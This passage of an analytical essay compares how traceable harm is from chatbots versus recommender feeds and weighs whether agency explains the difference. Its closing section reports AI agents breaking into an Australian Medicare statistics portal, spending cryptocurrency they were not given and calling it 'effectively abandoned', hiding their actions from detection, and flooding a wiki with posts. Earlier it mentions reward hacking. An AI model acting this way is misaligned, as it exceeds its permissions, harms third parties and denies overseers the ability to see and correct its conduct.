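Other ways of measuring agency have the same problem. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score systems on autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. On their scale, the Go-playing program AlphaGo scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy but lower on the other three. They didn't score a feed, but it would probably also score higher than a chatbot on some dimensions and lower on others. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats agency and autonomy as separate properties and describes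 an agent that has more of one but less of the other than the agent it is compared with.

Chatbots and recommender feeds are also merging. *NEXT* (2026) describes a feed in which a model that processes both video and language reasons about what to show next. The feed still shows other people's videos, but it uses the same sort of technology as a chatbot. Adding the model to the recommender of a platform with about 100 million users increased watch time by 0.53%.

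It is reasonable, then, to call a chatbot more agentic than most existing feeds. That is not enough to support the objection, which is that agency explains the difference in harm.

### What else differs

At least five differences other than agency could explain why a chatbot's harm is easier to trace than a recommender feed's. For each one, a specific change would narrow the gap without changing the system's agency.

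| Difference | Chatbot | Feed | A change that would narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the output | The company's model | Mostly strangers | The company's own staff make the videos |
| Whether users disclose their state of mind | They often type it | They mostly watch and scroll | The feed asks users every night how they feel |
| Whether the company keeps the text | Often until the user deletes it | Some downloads cover only two weeks | The chatbot company deletes chats after two weeks |
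| How sudden the injury is | Sudden in many publicised cases | Gradual in most lawsuits | Researchers compare injuries of the same kind |
| Which law applies | Plaintiffs can argue that the words are the company's own | Section 230 blocks many claims about posts | Congress repeals Section 230 |

Suppose Colin's video app made its own videos, asked him about his mood each night and kept every answer. After his admission, his sister could read how his fears had grown and see which of the company's videos he had watched on each date. She would have much of the evidence that the chat log offers. If the chatbot company instead deleted his conversations after two weeks, she would lose most of the record for April. Neither change would make the ranking formula or the chatbot more or less agentic.

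Agency is partly connected to these differences. A chatbot can write its own replies only because nobody has specified them in advance, and people confide in it partly because it can respond to anything. Colin wouldn't confide his fears to a recommender feed. Underspecification, one of the marks of agency, may therefore make harm easier to trace, because it leads users to leave more evidence.

Whether an injury is sudden or gradual seems to depend more on the kind of injury than on the technology. Nylah Anderson's mother alleges that a feed caused her daughter's sudden death, which could be traced to one type of video. In the trials of covert persuasion and dependence, chatbots had gradual effects that were hard to attribute to them in any one person, even with complete transcripts. Gradual injuries can also leave a record, as in the inquest into Molly Russell's death, which could count thousands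 of posts she had interacted with.

Today's chatbots and feeds differ in agency, authorship, disclosure, storage and law, so comparing them can't show what agency contributes. A fairer test would change only agency. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) does something like this for a different question, how people assign causality to AI. Its scenarios vary how autonomous the AI is and keep its other abilities the same.

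### What defenders of the warning can say

Chan and colleagues do not claim that all harm from agentic systems is diffuse. They anticipate several kinds of harm, including the concentration of power among the people who build the systems, and reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in how its designers measure success. Their example of reward hacking is a program that played a boat-racing game by circling to collect points without finishing the course, which anyone watching would notice at once. A sudden, obvious injury from a chatbot is therefore compatible with their paper.

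This defence works, but it leaves the warning with little content. If the claim is only that agentic systems could do diffuse harm, no evidence from chatbots could count against it, and ordinary automated decision-making already does such harm. A more useful claim would be that, other things being equal, diffuse harm becomes more common as agency increases. Chan and colleagues seem open to testing this, since they call for ways of measuring agency that would help researchers study when agency causes harm and when it merely accompanies harm.

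The publicised chatbot cases may also be only the small part of the harm that people can trace. Suppose that in a year a chatbot injures 50 people through specific advice and 950 through months of lost sleep and isolation. If families can trace 40 of the 50 and only 10 of the 950, 80% of the known cases come from specific advice, although 95% of the injuries are gradual. The reporting bias that distorts incident counts would produce this pattern. That bias is a good reason to doubt that chatbot harm is mostly traceable, but it isn't evidence that so many gradual injuries occur. The trials found only mild gradual effects.

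Today's chatbots may also be a poor guide to agents that run for months. Suppose Colin lets an agent manage his calendar and messages. In January he mentions that he is tired, and the agent declines a dinner invitation. It declines several more over the spring, each time for a sensible reason, and by autumn his friends have stopped asking. The log contains every message, but no single refusal made his friends stop asking. Chan and colleagues make the related point that analysing one decision is probably not enough to understand the plan behind a long series of them.

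This defence seems the most promising because it identifies how agency could make harm harder to trace even when the records are perfect. A simple rule that declined every invitation after 8 p.m. could have isolated Colin just as thoroughly, but his sister could read and understand the rule in a few seconds. With the agent, she would have to work out from hundreds of separate decisions whether there was a pattern and what had produced it.

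### OpenAI's agent incidents

OpenAI's reports on its own agents offer a limited check on these ideas. The company had published 19 cases by mid-October 2026, according to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most were from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The cases mainly involve agents acting without permission, not people becoming ill. OpenAI also warned that an earlier set of disclosures did not show how often such behaviour happens (Global News, *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*).

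The breach of an Australian government website shows how a sudden event can take months to come to light. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency noticed the email the next day. These dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). According to Jose and Thomas's *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (2026), the portal held totals rather than individual medical records, and the government's own systems had not detected the intrusion.

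This was not a delayed harm in Chan and colleagues' sense, because the agent got in within about an hour and only the discovery was late. It also wasn't diffuse, since only one agent and one portal were involved. Once OpenAI found the right log, there was little doubt about what the agent had done.

Attribution was difficult because the agency had no log of the agent's work. Colin knows that he talked to a chatbot and can download the conversation, but the Australian officials had not used OpenAI's agent and had no reason to ask the company for anything. Directness of impact can make attribution harder in this way, because a system that acts on the world without going through its user can harm people who don't know it exists, while the company holds the evidence.

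An agent's logs can be more informative than a chat transcript when someone does examine them. In June, another OpenAI model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Forlini reports that the model questioned in its written reasoning whether it had permission, and later described the funds as "effectively abandoned". Neither Colin's chat log nor his exposure record contains comparable reasoning, although a model's written reasoning may not fully explain why it acted.

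Some agents also make their actions harder to discover. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and tried to avoid detection or conceal its actions. The list includes only cases that somebody found, so it can't show how often concealment succeeds.

The published incident most like diffuse harm involved DSEwiki, a German website for software developors that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history. They had a good chance of noticing the posts because there were so many on one nearly abandoned site. If the agents had left one post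 on each of 17,000 busy sites, each site's owner would have seen only one odd post.
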